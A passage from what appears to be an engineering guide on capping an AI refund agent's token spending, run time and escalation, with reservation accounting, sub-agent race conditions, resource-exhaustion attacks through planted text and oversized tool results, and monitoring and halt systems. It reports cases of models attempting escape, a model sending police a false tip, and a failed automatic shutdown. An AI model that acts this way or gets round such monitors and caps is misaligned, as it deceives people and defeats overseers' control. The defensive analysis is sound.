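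A cap also does not detect whether the work is already finished. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in successful coding runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct solution, depending on the setting. Yang, Xue and colleagues tried ending a run once its tests had passed twice on the same version of the code. When they repeated this on 386 new runs, it cut the cost by about 23% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, though the sample was too small to rule out a drop of more than two points.

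The shop has better evidence of completion than a coding agent gets from its own tests. Once the ledger contains the right payment and the help desk has the e-mail, the claim needs no further steps, so the run can end there without losing a successful refund, however many steps it has taken.

### Time limits for tools and whole runs

The shop should base each tool's time limit on that tool's response times. If the order database answers 99.9% of queries within two seconds, a limit of five seconds is reasonable, because the agent can safely repeat a query. The payment service needs a longer limit, because after a timeout there, staff have to check whether the refund went through.

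Limits on single calls don't bound the whole run. If each of 25 steps includes a tool call that takes 29 of its permitted 30 seconds, the tools alone take more than 12 minutes and no call times out. The shop therefore needs a time limit for the whole run. The experiments in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) used a limit of 60 minutes, but the limit should be much shorter when a customer is waiting in a chat window.

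A run's time limit should not include time the agent spends waiting for a person. Otherwise, a manager who approves a refund the next morning will find that the run has expired. The wait can have its own deadline, based on how long the shop is willing to leave the customer without an answer.

How long a run takes also depends on things the agent doesn't control. When the model provider is busy, the same five steps may take three times as long. If many runs reach their time limit in the same hour, the shop should check its own databases and the provider before it blames the agent or changes the limit.

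Agents seem to cope better with a limited number of turns than with a deadline. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations with limits of five to nine turns, but did poorly when they had to finish by a certain time. The two settings differed in several ways, so difficulty in judging elapsed time is only one possible explanation. Still, a shop that wants to warn its agent about a limit should probably express the warning in steps.

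### Hard but valuable claims

The main objection to fixed caps is that they can end the runs in which the agent is most useful. For example, if a wholesale customer returns forty products worth €8,000, the agent has to look up the terms for each product, so a cap of 25 steps will end the run however well the agent works. Wholesale returns are rare, so the loss looks negligible when averaged over all claims.

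An easy task can also produce a long run, though. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts had estimated how long each task would take a programmer. Agents used more tokens on about 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes than on the average task rated at over an hour. If the shop gave every long run more steps, much of the extra money would go to agents that weren't making progress.

The shop can base the decision on what a correct ending is worth. Let *p* be the probability that the run will still end correctly, *v* the value of that to the shop and *r* the expected cost of the remaining steps. Leaving aside the harm of a wrong ending, the run is worth continuing if:

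*p·v* > *r*

In the example above, *p* is 0.1 after step 25 and *r* is €0.75 with caching, so *v* has to exceed €7.50. A wholesale return that would take a clerk two hours exceeds that threshold, but a lamp refund that a clerk could settle for €4 doesn't. The wholesale return's *p* is probably much higher too, because 25 steps are normal for such a claim.

A simpler method is to base the cap on something the shop knows at the start, such as the number of products. A cap of 15 steps plus two for each product would allow 95 steps for forty products. The shop also has to raise the other limits, because a run that long would pass 1 million tokens at about step 30. The program should take the number of products from the order database rather than from the customer, who could invent a long list to get a larger budget.

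Another approach is to start with a low cap and extend it when needed. Gao and Peng gave agents the median number of steps and, if that ran out before the agent had produced a solution, extended it once to the 75th percentile. This cost 12% to 24% less than a fixed cap at the 75th percentile. The three models solved 70, 64 and 59 of 100 tasks, compared with 71, 65 and 57 under the fixed cap. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for any change in the number of tasks solved.

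An operator can also try to predict which runs will fail and stop them early. *BAGEN* (2026) ended runs that the model itself predicted could not succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts failure from the model's internal activations and lets the operator choose what share of the runs that would succeed must be allowed to finish. In its best results in two simulated environments, it saved 60% and 55% of the generated tokens with that share set at 90%, and 45% and 42% with it set at 95%. The shop couldn't use this method with a model it reaches only through a provider's interface, because it has no access to the activations.

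Restarting a doubtful run is rarely a good use of its remaining budget. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested this on coding agents whose first attempt and any restart shared a limit of 75,000 tokens, of which the first attempt had already used 20,000. Letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than all 56 restart policies, because nearly all runs needed more than the 55,000 tokens left for a restart. For the wholesale return, the shop would therefore do better to extend the existing run, which has already checked the terms for some of the products.

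## Enforcing limits while the agent runs

A limit has no effect unless ordinary code checks each run's consumption against it and blocks further calls once the run reaches it. The agent can't do this reliably because models estimate their own token use poorly. In *BAGEN*, even models trained on budget estimation predicted ranges that contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

### Observing, checking and reserving

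Suppose a run has a cap of 100,000 tokens and has used 92,000. The next model call will send 7,000 tokens and may return up to 5,000, so it may use up to 12,000.

Software that only observes spending might send an alert at 90,000 tokens. The call goes ahead anyway, and so does every call after it.

Software that checks after each call compares the tokens already used with the cap. Since 92,000 is less than 100,000, it allows the call. If the call uses all 12,000 tokens, the total reaches 104,000. The software then refuses the next call, but the shop still owes the provider for the 4,000 tokens over the cap.

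With a reservation, the software adds the most the call could use to the run's total before sending the call. The sum is 104,000, which is over the limit, so the software refuses the call and the total stays at 92,000.

The refused call might have fitted, because a reply of only 500 tokens would have ended the run at 99,500. The software can't know the reply's length in advance, but it could lower the output limit to 1,000 tokens so that even the longest reply fits. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent framework that similarly limits each reply to the tokens left in the budget. If input counts against the same budget, the software has to subtract it before setting the limit. A lower limit can also cut the model off halfway through a tool call, and the shop then pays for text it can't use.

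If usage is checked after each call, a single agent can exceed its cap by at most one call. The shop's prompts start at 5,000 tokens and grow by 2,000 at each step, so the thirtieth call takes a run from 957,000 tokens to a little over 1,020,000. That exceeds a cap of 1 million by about 2%, which most operators could tolerate. The overrun becomes serious when one call uses a large share of the cap or when many calls run at once.

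### How a reservation works

The program first works out the most the call can use by counting the input and adding the output limit. It then checks that this amount is available and subtracts it from the balance, in one indivisible operation. It sends the call only after making this reservation. When the reply arrives, the program records the actual use and returns the rest to the balance. If a run has used 80,000 of its 100,000 tokens and reserves 12,000, it has 8,000 left for other calls. If the call then uses 7,500, the program returns the other 4,500, raising the balance to 12,500.

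*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, distinguishes reserving tokens before a call from a "preflight" check, which tests whether the call fits within the limit but sets nothing aside. Another call can use the same tokens between the check and the call. The system also saves each reservation to durable storage before it sends the call, so the reservation survives a crash.

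Settling is harder when a call fails. If the program can confirm that the call never started, it can release the whole reservation. If the connection breaks after the program has sent the call, the provider may have charged for it. *Agent libOS* then counts the full reservation as used unless it has a better measurement. The run may lose some budget it didn't use, but a missing reply can't push it over its cap.

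A reservation controls only spending. If the accounting fails after the agent has refunded Maria, the shop has still paid her.

### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, reported between 2023 and 2026. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, and another lost $235 in four days because of a fault in a coding agent. In one framework, a single call by its own "observer" model used as many as 2 million tokens, so operators should also cap any monitoring that uses a language model.

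The catalogue has 47 further entries that aren't confirmed overruns: 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause.

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Storage amplification | 13 |
| No budget feature in the framework | 12 |
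| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that never reached the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The ranking is tentative because a second person who assigned causes independently agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Many entries fit several causes. For example, a framework that ignores the user's retry limit has both a retry loop and a setting that never reached the provider. The two raters agreed much more closely on whether an entry was a bug or a feature request, with a kappa of 0.84.

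The catalogue doesn't measure how often agents overrun their budgets. Khan chose projects that had a budget option or an issue about runaway spending, then searched them for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", so the catalogue contains failures but no count of the runs that went well. It also omits closed products and overruns that nobody reported in public. To test whether the search terms had produced the pattern, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without them and found possible overruns or related gaps in 12. This makes it more likely that the problem is common to many projects, but it doesn't give a rate per run.

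### Limits on calls and checks after calls

Many frameworks let developers limit the number of calls, and some developers treat this limit as a spending cap. Khan tested whether a call limit can replace a spending cap, using an agent stuck in a retry loop and a cap of $0.0054. Khan ran each setting ten times with each model. The table shows average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
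|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% |
| Cost check after each call | 116% | 168% |
| LiteLLM gateway budget | 105% | 168% |
| Khan's reservation system | 12% | 0% |

Under CrewAI's limit, spending stayed below the cap with one model but reached almost 14 times the cap with the other. A limit on calls can't hold spending to a fixed amount, because the price and length of each call depend on the model. The two checks on money did far better. Their overruns look large mainly because the cap covered only a few calls, and even spending at 1,395% of the cap came to less than 8 cents.

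In the last row, Khan's system spent nothing with Claude Haiku 4.5 because it refused even the first call as too expensive for the cap, so it stayed within budget but did no work. An operator who sets a cap should check that it covers at least the largest possible first call.

Khan repeated the test with a cap of $0.02 and another Claude model. The five alternatives overran in all 30 trials, and the reservation system overran in none. These trials used a setting that makes a model's replies nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one observation per system. A separate series of 160 trials is better evidence because those trials were more varied. In that series, the reservation system never overran and never refused a call it should have allowed.

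How well a spending cap holds depends on how the software estimates the largest possible cost. A simplified Python version of Khan's system used a cruder estimate and exceeded the $0.0054 cap by 68% with Claude Haiku 4.5. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the better estimate did as well as Khan's full system, so the programming language didn't cause the overrun.

### Two sub-agents and one balance

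A check that works for a single agent can fail when the agent divides its work among sub-agents that run at the same time and share its budget.

Suppose the shop's agent hands a wholesale return to sub-agents A and B. They share a budget of 100,000 tokens and have used 80,000. Each is about to make a call that may use 12,000.

1. A reads the balance, works out that its call would bring the total to 92,000, and decides to proceed.
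2. Before A has recorded anything, B reads the same 80,000 and reaches the same conclusion.
3. Both send their calls, and the total can reach 104,000.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operation happens first. Testing can easily miss it because each sub-agent's code looks correct and the fault appears only when the budget is nearly used up. The usual remedy is a lock that lets only one sub-agent at a time read and change the balance. Sub-agent A reserves 12,000 tokens under the lock, B then reads 92,000, and the program refuses B's call. The lock has to cover both the check and the reservation, but the program can release it before the slow model call begins.

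Khan tested this with three sub-agents sharing a budget of 60 units, worth 0.06 cents. Each call cost 23 units, and the software's upper estimate was 31 per call. Without a lock, the three sub-agents made their calls and spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a properly locked counter, the overrun never occurred because two reservations of 31 units exceed 60, so only one sub-agent could proceed. The unlocked code would have stayed within a budget of 70 units, so an operator could run it for months and discover the fault only after lowering the budget.

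The shop could instead split the budget among the sub-agents. In *Token Budgets*, a three-way split of 60 units left each sub-agent with 20, too little for a single call, so none did any work. With 100 units, all three finished and together used 69. A split needs no lock while the sub-agents work, but one can run out while another has plenty left. A shared pool avoids that, though the quickest sub-agent may take most of it. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents sharing a pool made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls.

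The program also has to prevent agents from creating budget by splitting it. An early version of *Concordat*, since fixed, accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 50,000 tokens could have given a sub-agent −10,000 and ended up with 60,000. In Khan's system, the Rust compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after giving it away. *Agent libOS* counts every call against the agent that made it and all the agents above it, so an agent can't get around its cap by delegating.

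A gateway that runs as several copies has the same problem as the sub-agents. If each copy keeps its own balance, a user whose calls go through four copies can spend up to four times the cap. The copies need to share one balance and update it in a single operation.

### Reasoning tokens and incomplete usage reports

A reservation is safe only if the call can't use more tokens than it reserved. Khan warns that reasoning models can exceed the reservation because they produce long intermediate text before they answer. According to Khan, providers charge for this hidden text even though the ordinary output limit doesn't restrict it, and it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. In the running example, if the model produced 20,000 hidden tokens, a call that reserved 12,000 tokens could be billed for up to 32,000.

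The shop should check whether its model's output limit includes reasoning. If it doesn't, and the provider offers a separate limit on reasoning, the shop can set that limit and add it to each reservation. If the provider offers no such limit, the shop can reserve a generous amount based on past calls, but then the cap is no longer certain to hold.

Settlement has a similar weakness, because the program usually takes the actual use from the provider's reply. If someone cancels a reply while it is arriving, the final token count may never reach the program. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported only half of what it charged, and 666 exceeded the cap. The average overshoot across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the record with the real bill after every three calls cut that average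 to 23%. Few providers are likely to underreport this much, and bills seldom arrive so quickly, but the shop should still compare its totals with the invoice regularly.

### Does reserving waste the budget?

Reservations tie up money that most calls never use. Khan compared reservations with actual costs over 5,190 calls. The default estimate, based on the text's length in bytes and a safety factor of two, reserved a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost and a median of 2.5 times. An estimate that adapted to earlier calls reserved a median of 2.1 times the cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own counter reduced the reservation to 1.0–1.1 times the cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

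For an agent that makes one call at a time, the waste is small and matters only near the cap, because the unused part of each reservation comes back as soon as the call ends. In one of Khan's tests, an agent with 40 tasks and a budget of $0.05 completed 22 and stopped after spending $0.0404, because the remaining $0.0096 didn't cover a full reservation. The shop can set the cap a little higher to compensate, since it knows from its log how much of each reservation usually comes back.

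The objection is stronger with many sub-agents. If ten of them each try to reserve 12,000 tokens from a balance of 100,000, only eight can work at once, even if each call uses only 4,000. The shop then has to choose between a slower but more exact estimate, a larger budget and fewer parallel calls.

Reservations can tie up cash if the shop prepays, but with monthly invoices they are only entries in the shop's own records. Khan calculates that an operator with a prepaid account and 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would need about $3,000 a day in reservations to cover $500 of spending. That figure is the total for the day, so the amount tied up at any moment is much lower if the sessions don't all run at once.

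### Agent code, gateway or provider

An operator can enforce a cap in three places, and different people can get around it in each.

| Place | What it can limit | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Single calls, sub-agents and runs | A developer who calls the model without using the counter, a restart that resets it, or an agent that can change its own program |
| Gateway | Every run, user and team whose calls pass through it | Anyone who holds the provider's key, and the gateway's administrator |
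| Provider | All use of an account or project, sometimes single sessions | Anyone with another account or provider, and account managers who can raise the cap |

**Agent code** is the easiest place to start enforcing limits. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit, can cap spending in dollars, but the cap covers only spending since the program's latest call to the kit. If a refund waits overnight for a manager and the program resumes the session with a new call, the count restarts at zero. With a $0.50 cap, a refund interrupted twice this way could therefore spend $1.50. The kit can also limit turns, but it counts only turns with tool calls, so the shop's five-step refund counts as four turns.

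**A gateway** can keep one balance across all of a user's runs, even after a restart. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* documents a gateway with caps for each key, user, team and agent session. A key can have both a daily and a monthly cap, so one day of heavy spending can't use up the whole month's budget. But the gateway compares past spending with the cap and doesn't reserve the cost of the next call. In the documentation's test, which sets a budget of a fraction of a cent, the first request succeeds and the gateway rejects the second.

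LiteLLM doesn't always enforce the caps an operator sets. If Dana's key belongs to a team, LiteLLM applies the team's budget and her budget within the team, but ignores her personal one. If the gateway runs without a database, it can't add up spending, so it logs a warning at startup and lets every request through. The shop should test each cap by setting it very low and checking that the gateway refuses calls.

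**The provider's cap** is the hardest limit for the agent's own code to avoid. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread in OpenAI's developer forum, describes an earlier monthly budget that only sent alerts. OpenAI now offers enforced monthly caps for an organisation or a project, as described in *Spend limits*. Once recorded spending reaches the cap, requests fail until somebody raises it or the next month begins. Enforcement isn't immediate, so spending can slightly exceed the cap.

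Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes monthly caps that each cover one service in one project. When spending reaches a cap, requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for any overrun. For the similar caps in Google's AI Studio, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives an enforcement delay of about ten minutes, so a fault that costs $50 a minute could add $500 after the cap is reached. If an engineer lifts a Google Cloud cap to restore service, it won't take effect again that month unless somebody raises its amount.

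Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap on a single session of an agent that Anthropic hosts. The cap covers model use, web searches and running time at list prices. The platform checks the total between model requests, so a session with a cap of 50 cents may pause at 53. All parallel threads share the cap, and each can overrun it by one request. A session that reaches the cap pauses and keeps its history, and raising the cap resumes it. While paused, the session still accepts the results of tool calls already under way, so the record of a payment, for example, isn't lost.

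These pages describe checks that count past spending but don't reserve the full cost of the next call. A shop that needs an exact cap has to add that reservation itself, preferably at the gateway. It should also set a monthly cap with the provider, in case someone uses the provider's key directly. The refund agent needs its own project for the monthly cap, because a cap on a shared project would also stop the shop's other agents.

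### Resource-exhaustion attacks

An outsider may also drive up the cost on purpose through a resource-exhaustion attack, which makes the agent consume far more than its task needs. The attacker only needs to control text that the agent reads. A customer could fill an order note with pages of repeated text, and every later model call would send those pages again. The attack can succeed even if Maria gets the right refund, because the excess cost is the harm. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues reported attacks that raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658.

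*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies three kinds of attack: text that stays in the history, very large tool results, and false errors that make the agent keep retrying. In its defence, the agent can act freely within each part of a task, but a program called the Host controls progress and budget.

Before the run, the Host loads a fixed graph of subtasks, each with its permitted tools, a budget account and a test of completion. For a refund, the subtasks could be finding the order, checking the policy, paying the refund and notifying the customer. The agent decides how to carry out each subtask, but it can't change their order or add new ones, since it could then get more budget by inventing work.

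The Host decides whether a subtask is complete by checking the business systems, and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. For example, the payment subtask would be complete only when the ledger contains the right refund. The Host then issues a certificate that unlocks the next subtask, and replaces the conversation so far with a short set of confirmed facts. This keeps later prompts short and prevents an attacker's text from carrying over to the next subtask. If the necessary facts don't fit the length limit, the Host raises an exception instead of cutting any.

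**One-time budgets.** Each subtask receives a budget once, and retrying, restarting or renaming it brings no more. Chen and colleagues derive the amount from normal runs. Because of reservations, a subtask needs more budget than it finally uses. If its first call reserves 12,000 tokens and uses 6,000, and its second reserves 14,000 and uses 7,000, the subtask uses 13,000 in total. But it needs 20,000 to be allowed to begin the second call. In general, its demand is:

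*Y* = max over all calls *j* of (tokens used before call *j* + largest possible use of call *j*)

For each training task, they take the subtask with the highest demand, and then the 95th percentile of these values across tasks. They test this figure on tasks left out of the calculation and adjust it so that it would have covered about 95% of them. The budget of a subtask is then:

*B* = 1.02 × max(*Ŷ*, *q*₁)

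Here *Ŷ* is the adjusted figure and *q*₁ is the largest possible use of the subtask's first call. The same *Ŷ* applies to every subtask of that type, so a simple policy check gets as much budget as a difficult search, and most of the check's budget remains unused until the check finishes.

The paper's formula requires at least 19 training tasks for the adjustment, and nearly all must be complete, because an incomplete task counts as having infinite demand. One of the five areas in the experiments had only three training tasks. In another, banking, agents completed only about half of the test tasks. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they met the requirement in these areas.

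**Reserve, dispatch, settle and release.** Every model call passes through the Host's gateway, which reserves the largest possible use, sends the call and settles the actual use. It then verifies the result before releasing it to the agent. The release step separates paying for a result from using it, so the gateway can hold back a suspicious reply even though the provider has charged for it. At every moment, the following equation must hold:

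*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*(subtasks) + *A*(unassigned) + *A*(recovery)

*H* is the cap for the whole run, *S* is what the run has spent, and *P* is what it has reserved for calls in progress. The other three terms are unspent amounts. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, the payment subtask might look like this:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask | Unassigned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
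| Subtask gets its budget | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Call reserves 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Call uses 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 23,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Subtask is complete | 7,000 | 0 | 0 | 83,000 | 10,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000. If one didn't, the shop would know that the software had wrongly removed or added budget. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, total use can't exceed *H*.

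The Host sets aside 10% of the cap as a recovery pool for subtasks that run out of budget, get stuck or hit a temporary fault. These subtasks share the pool and three recovery attempts per run, and nothing refills either. An attacker who keeps causing failures can therefore use up the pool but can't obtain more budget. Before a new attempt, the Host checks what the interrupted one did outside the agent. If a payment went through, the Host doesn't repeat it, and if the Host can't tell whether it did, it doesn't allow a retry. This would prevent a second refund when the reply to the first is slow.

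### How well Bounded Autonomy worked

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 simulated service tasks with two models from 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline was an agent with the same task graph but without the budgets, completion certificates or gateway controls.

Without attacks, it did little harm to task success or token use. The success rate stayed at 76% with Qwen and rose from 83% to 86% with DeepSeek. Average token use changed by +0.2% and −1.4%, respectively, but with Qwen, telecom tasks used 9% more tokens and banking tasks 20% fewer. The paper doesn't measure delay, although each call has to wait for the gateway to store its reservation and verify the result.

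The next table shows the strongest version of each attack with Qwen. Without an attack, the unprotected agent used about 179,000 tokens per task.

| Attack | Tokens per task, unprotected | Tokens per task, protected | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 128 KiB texts that stay in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| 512 KiB added to one tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
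| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence cut token use by 77% against large tool results but by only 5% against false errors, which hadn't raised token use much to begin with. Against text that stays in the history, it cut token use by 23%, but the agent completed 43% of the tasks instead of 57%. That saving could fail to be worthwhile for a shop that has to settle the remaining claims by hand. Token savings with DeepSeek followed the same pattern.

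The recovery pool raised the success rate, averaged over all strengths of each attack, from 21–31% to 55–64%. The runs used only 19–39% of the pool. Without a way to recover, strict budgets would have let the attacker stop most of the work, which may be what the attacker wants.

The experiment doesn't show that an operator needs the whole system. The unprotected agent had no token budget, and Chen and colleagues didn't test an agent with just one reserved cap for the whole run. They also didn't separate the effect of the budgets from that of the gateway's limit on the size of tool results, and that limit might account for much of the 77%. The shop could begin with the size limit and one cap per run, since both are much easier to build.

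### Trust assumptions and open-ended tasks

Spending is guaranteed to stay below *H* only if the Host and the gateway are uncompromised and the agent has no other route to the model or the tools. The provider must also count input correctly and enforce the output limit, so hidden reasoning tokens outside that limit would break the guarantee. The business systems must report their state accurately, or the Host will certify work that never happened.

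Refunds meet these conditions fairly well, because the subtasks are known in advance and the shop can test each one in a database. But if the tests are poorly written, the Host will certify payments like the Novak refund.

Open-ended work is a poor fit. Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why returns of one lamp have doubled. Nobody can list the subtasks beforehand, because each finding determines what to examine next, and no database records whether the explanation is right. The shop can still put one reserved cap on the whole run and let the agent organise its own work. The cap limits what the investigation can cost, but a person has to judge whether the answer was worth it.

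## Stop and escalation rules

A stop is any intervention that prevents an agent's next action, and an escalation passes a decision to a person with the authority to make it. For example, when a run reaches its limit, the gateway stops the agent by refusing its next call. By then the agent may have paid a customer without telling her, or it may be waiting for a reply from the payment service. The shop has to choose in advance which signals lead to which response, because a normal refund takes less than 14 seconds and staff can't discuss what to do in that time.

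### Eight responses

The table lists the available responses, starting with the one that interrupts the least legitimate work.

| Response | What happens | What a false alarm interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The software records the signal and the run continues | Nothing |
| Alert | The software notifies a person and the run continues | A few minutes of that person's day |
| Slow down | The gateway delays calls, for example by allowing one refund a minute | Nothing, but customers wait longer |
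| Refuse one call | The gateway rejects a tool call, and the agent can try something else | One action |
| Pause | The program saves the run and takes no further step until somebody resumes it | One claim, until somebody answers |
| End the run | The program closes the run, and a clerk or a new run takes over the claim | One claim, including some finished work |
| Revoke credentials | The payment service no longer accepts the agent's credentials | All of the agent's refunds, though it can still read orders |
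| Halt all agents | The gateway refuses every model call and tool call | The work of every agent in the shop |

A response further down the table doesn't always protect the shop better. Refusing the Novak payment would have saved €60, but halting every agent a second after the payment would have saved nothing. Slowing down a script that sends thousands of messages gives somebody time to look at them, but it doesn't prevent an isolated wrong refund.

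The shop should usually choose the mildest response that prevents the next harmful action. If Maria's account number doesn't match the one on the order, the gateway can refuse the payment and the agent can ask Maria for her order number. If forty claims show the same mismatch within an hour, somebody has probably renamed a database field. The next claim will then go wrong too, so the shop should revoke the agent's payment credentials until an engineer finds the cause.

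A monitor can also combine responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. It then blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a human, who can investigate without hurry because the action has already been prevented.

### Alerts and escalations

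An alert informs someone, but the run continues whether or not that person reads it. An escalation requires a particular person to make a decision before the action can proceed.

Suppose the agent wants to refund €400 for an armchair, and the software messages Dana, who may only approve refunds up to €100. If the payment goes ahead without waiting for a reply, the message is an alert. To escalate the decision, the software must hold the payment and ask someone whose limit is at least €400, because Dana could only pass the message on or ignore it.

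An escalation also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's own research. If a monitor finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they have not confirmed that the alarm is real.

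### Rules for the refund agent

The shop could use the following rules. The people and times are invented.

| Signal | Immediate response | Person responsible | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's account differs from the account on the order | Refuse the payment; if the agent can't resolve the difference, pause the run | Support team leader | 4 working hours | The money stays on hold and the claim goes to the head of customer service |
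| The refund exceeds €200 | Pause before payment | Support team leader, or the head of customer service above €500 | 1 working day | The claim goes to the next manager, still unpaid |
| The outcome of a payment is unknown | End the run and block new payments for the claim | Payments clerk | 2 working hours | The block remains and the finance manager takes over |
| The same call has returned the same result four times | Refuse further repetitions; end the run if the agent continues | Support clerk | Same working day | The claim moves to the front of the next day's queue |
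| The run reaches 15 steps | Warn the agent | Nobody | None | The run continues to its hard limit of 25 |
| The run reaches 25 steps | End the run | Support clerk | Same working day | The claim moves to the front of the next day's queue |
| The route is rare, but every outcome check passes | Log | Process analyst | Weekly review | The entry stays in the log |
| The ledger contains a refund that is missing from the log | Revoke the agent's payment credentials | On-call engineer | 15 minutes | The credentials stay revoked and the head of IT is called |
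| The gateway can't record calls | Halt all agents | On-call engineer | 15 minutes | The agents stay halted and the head of IT is called |

Under these rules, a payment stays on hold if nobody responds. That is the right default, but it could delay a refund past the date by which the customer may have a legal right to receive it. Each escalation therefore leads to another person, so that a claim isn't held indefinitely because two managers are on holiday. The shop should also tell the customer that somebody is reviewing her claim.

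More people should be allowed to stop an agent than to restart it. Any clerk on duty could be allowed to pause refunds, since an unnecessary pause usually delays them by only some minutes. Restarting refunds too early can send money to more strangers, so the responsible person named in the table should make that decision, and the log should record it.

For some signals, the software acts before a person is called. When an unexplained refund appears in the ledger, for example, the software immediately revokes the agent's credentials. If the on-call engineer is asleep, fifteen minutes pass before anyone else is called, but the agent can't make payments during that time. If the rule relied on the engineer to revoke the credentials, the agent could keep making payments until someone responded.

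### Detection delay and stopping speed

How much an agent does before it is stopped depends on how long people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. Two cases from 2026 illustrate different parts of this delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports several unintended actions by the company's Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved killing, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging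 in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The tip was flagged as spam and the police never investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

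A faster way to stop the model would have made no difference, because the submission was over almost at once and nobody was looking for it. Holding every form submission until a check had approved it might have helped, as might reviewing each day's submissions the next morning. Anthropic's classifier for escapes would probably not have flagged the tip, since the model was supposed to be on the internet. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

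The other case is OpenAI's central system for halting research jobs, which stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, includes the system among the company's safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it in more detail.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains where the 35 seconds come from. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. Permissions are cached for a short time, so a job can continue briefly on an old permission. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

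A halt that takes 35 seconds is too slow to prevent a particular refund, though it would be fast for a training job that runs for weeks. In the normal trace, the agent requests the payment about eight seconds after the run begins, and the run ends in under 14. With 10,000 runs a day, a new one starts every 8.6 seconds on average, so about four more refunds would begin during the halt. If all of them went wrong, the shop would lose perhaps €240, which it could bear. A central halt is therefore useful against a fault that affects many runs, but a check at the gateway has to stop the individual payment.

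The time before the decision can be much longer than the halt itself. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to clear it. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the 35-second halt is about 1% of the total time.

A stop can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes an incident in September 2026 in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then didn't work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. At the shop, roughly 1,040 refunds would begin in that time.

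The acknowledgement after three minutes confirms only that somebody had seen the alert, so the shop should instead measure the time until the agent's last action. It should also rehearse each stop regularly, for example by revoking a test agent's credentials and checking that the payment service refuses its next request.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, OpenAI's research jobs lose permission to run, which engineers call failing closed. The shop would want payments to fail closed too, because a refund that is an hour late is better than one nobody can control. It could let the agent keep answering questions about delivery dates, since those answers do little harm if they go unmonitored for an hour.

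### What a stop leaves behind

A stop prevents the next action, but it doesn't undo earlier ones. What remains depends on where in the refund the run was interrupted.

| Last completed action | What the stop leaves | What somebody has to do |
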